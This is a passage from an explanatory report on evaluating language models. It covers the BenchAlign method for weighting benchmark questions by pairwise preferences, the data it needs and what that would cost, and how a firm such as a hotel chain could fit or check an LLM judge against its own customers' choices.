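BenchAlign does not use a judge after training. It is based on the premise that some questions in an ordinary benchmark predict people's preferences, but that weighting all questions equally hides this. Suppose people prefer model A to model B, but A answers only the third of three questions correctly and B only the other two. With equal weights, B wins by two-thirds to one-third. If the third question has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

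Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, find such weights in three steps:

1. They record which questions each model answered correctly and obtain a preference ranking of the same models.
2. They split the ranking into pairs, each with a preferred model.
3. A simple one-layer network adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is large when the preferred model of a pair has the lower weighted score.

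A new model then only has to answer the questions. The team used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering 4,576 models and 21,606 questions. They trained on the smaller models and tested on held-out larger ones.

For models with at least 70 billion parameters, BenchAlign ordered 62% to 78% of pairs correctly, depending on the target preference. Two earlier methods, which shorten a benchmark without using preferences, ordered 48% to 58% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the held-out models were chosen at random instead of by size, BenchAlign's accuracy rose to 79–89%, partly because the test models were more similar to the training models.

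The study simulated preferences with reward models instead of asking people to rank these models. The reward models scored answers to a benchmark of precise instructions. Those used for helpfulness were trained on human ratings, while those used for honesty were trained on GPT-4's feedback. Accuracy differed even between the two simulated versions of helpfulness. On the largest models, BenchAlign matched one on 78% of pairs and the other on 62%.

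The paper measures the data it needed by the number of models, not ranked pairs. When the team added models to the training data from smallest to largest, the results were no better than chance below 500 models and levelled off at about 1,000. A full ranking of 1,000 models contains 499,500 pairs. People would not have to judge every pair, but if each model needed 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, the ranking would take 500,000 votes and cost about £1.25 million at HUMAINE's rates. Arena ranks only 427 text models.

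A much smaller, better-chosen set of models might be enough, because the first 300 were tiny and probably too weak to be informative. The method is a promising way to reuse old benchmarks, but it is not a cheap replacement for human evaluation until somebody tries it with real votes on a few dozen models.

### Whose preferences the substitute copies

A model or benchmark fitted to one population's judgments reflects that population's tastes. For example, a model that perfectly imitated HUMAINE's younger participants would poorly predict what its older participants prefer. An accurate imitation also reproduces people's mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors in confident answers.

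Benchmarks also inherit the topics of the prompts they draw on, and filtering can narrow that range. Arena's prompts already lean towards software, and Arena-Hard-Auto kept the difficult, technical ones. Its filter gave low scores to topics such as flirtatious text messages, and would probably have scored a request for a wedding letter little higher. Arena-Hard-Auto's high agreement with Arena therefore shows that it can substitute for Arena's voters on hard English prompts, but provides no new evidence about other people's preferences.

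A firm can fit a judge to its own users. The hotel chain, for example, could collect guests' choices between pairs of answers and train a judge to predict them. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) proposes one way to do this, by learning a short numerical prefix for the judge's instructions instead of retraining the whole model. Arena's success with AutoEval supports the idea, but Arena had millions of votes to learn from, while a hotel chain might have a few hundred.

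A few hundred votes are still enough to choose among existing judges. If a judge agrees with guests on about 75% of their choices, 290 choices, costing about £720 at £2.50 each, would be enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. Han and Kim, and Bavaresco and colleagues, recommend such a check before anyone relies on a judge. The chain should also confirm that the judge ranks a few models as guests do, since a judge can agree with guests on most single answers and still rank the models differently.

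The firm could also use its human votes to correct the judge's verdicts. *AutoEval Done Right*, a 2025 conference paper unrelated to Arena's product, describes how to combine a small human sample with many machine labels without the machine's bias distorting the estimate. But Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates. In that case, a comparison that needed 1,050 votes would still need about 525.

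Fitting the judge to the hotel chain's own guests deals with the mismatch of tastes and topics, but the judge still learns to predict which answers guests choose, and those may be wrong. For a booking, the chain can check the reservation directly. If there is no record to check, as when a guest asks which room would suit a wheelchair user, the chain could have staff who know the hotel label the answers and fit the judge to those labels instead.
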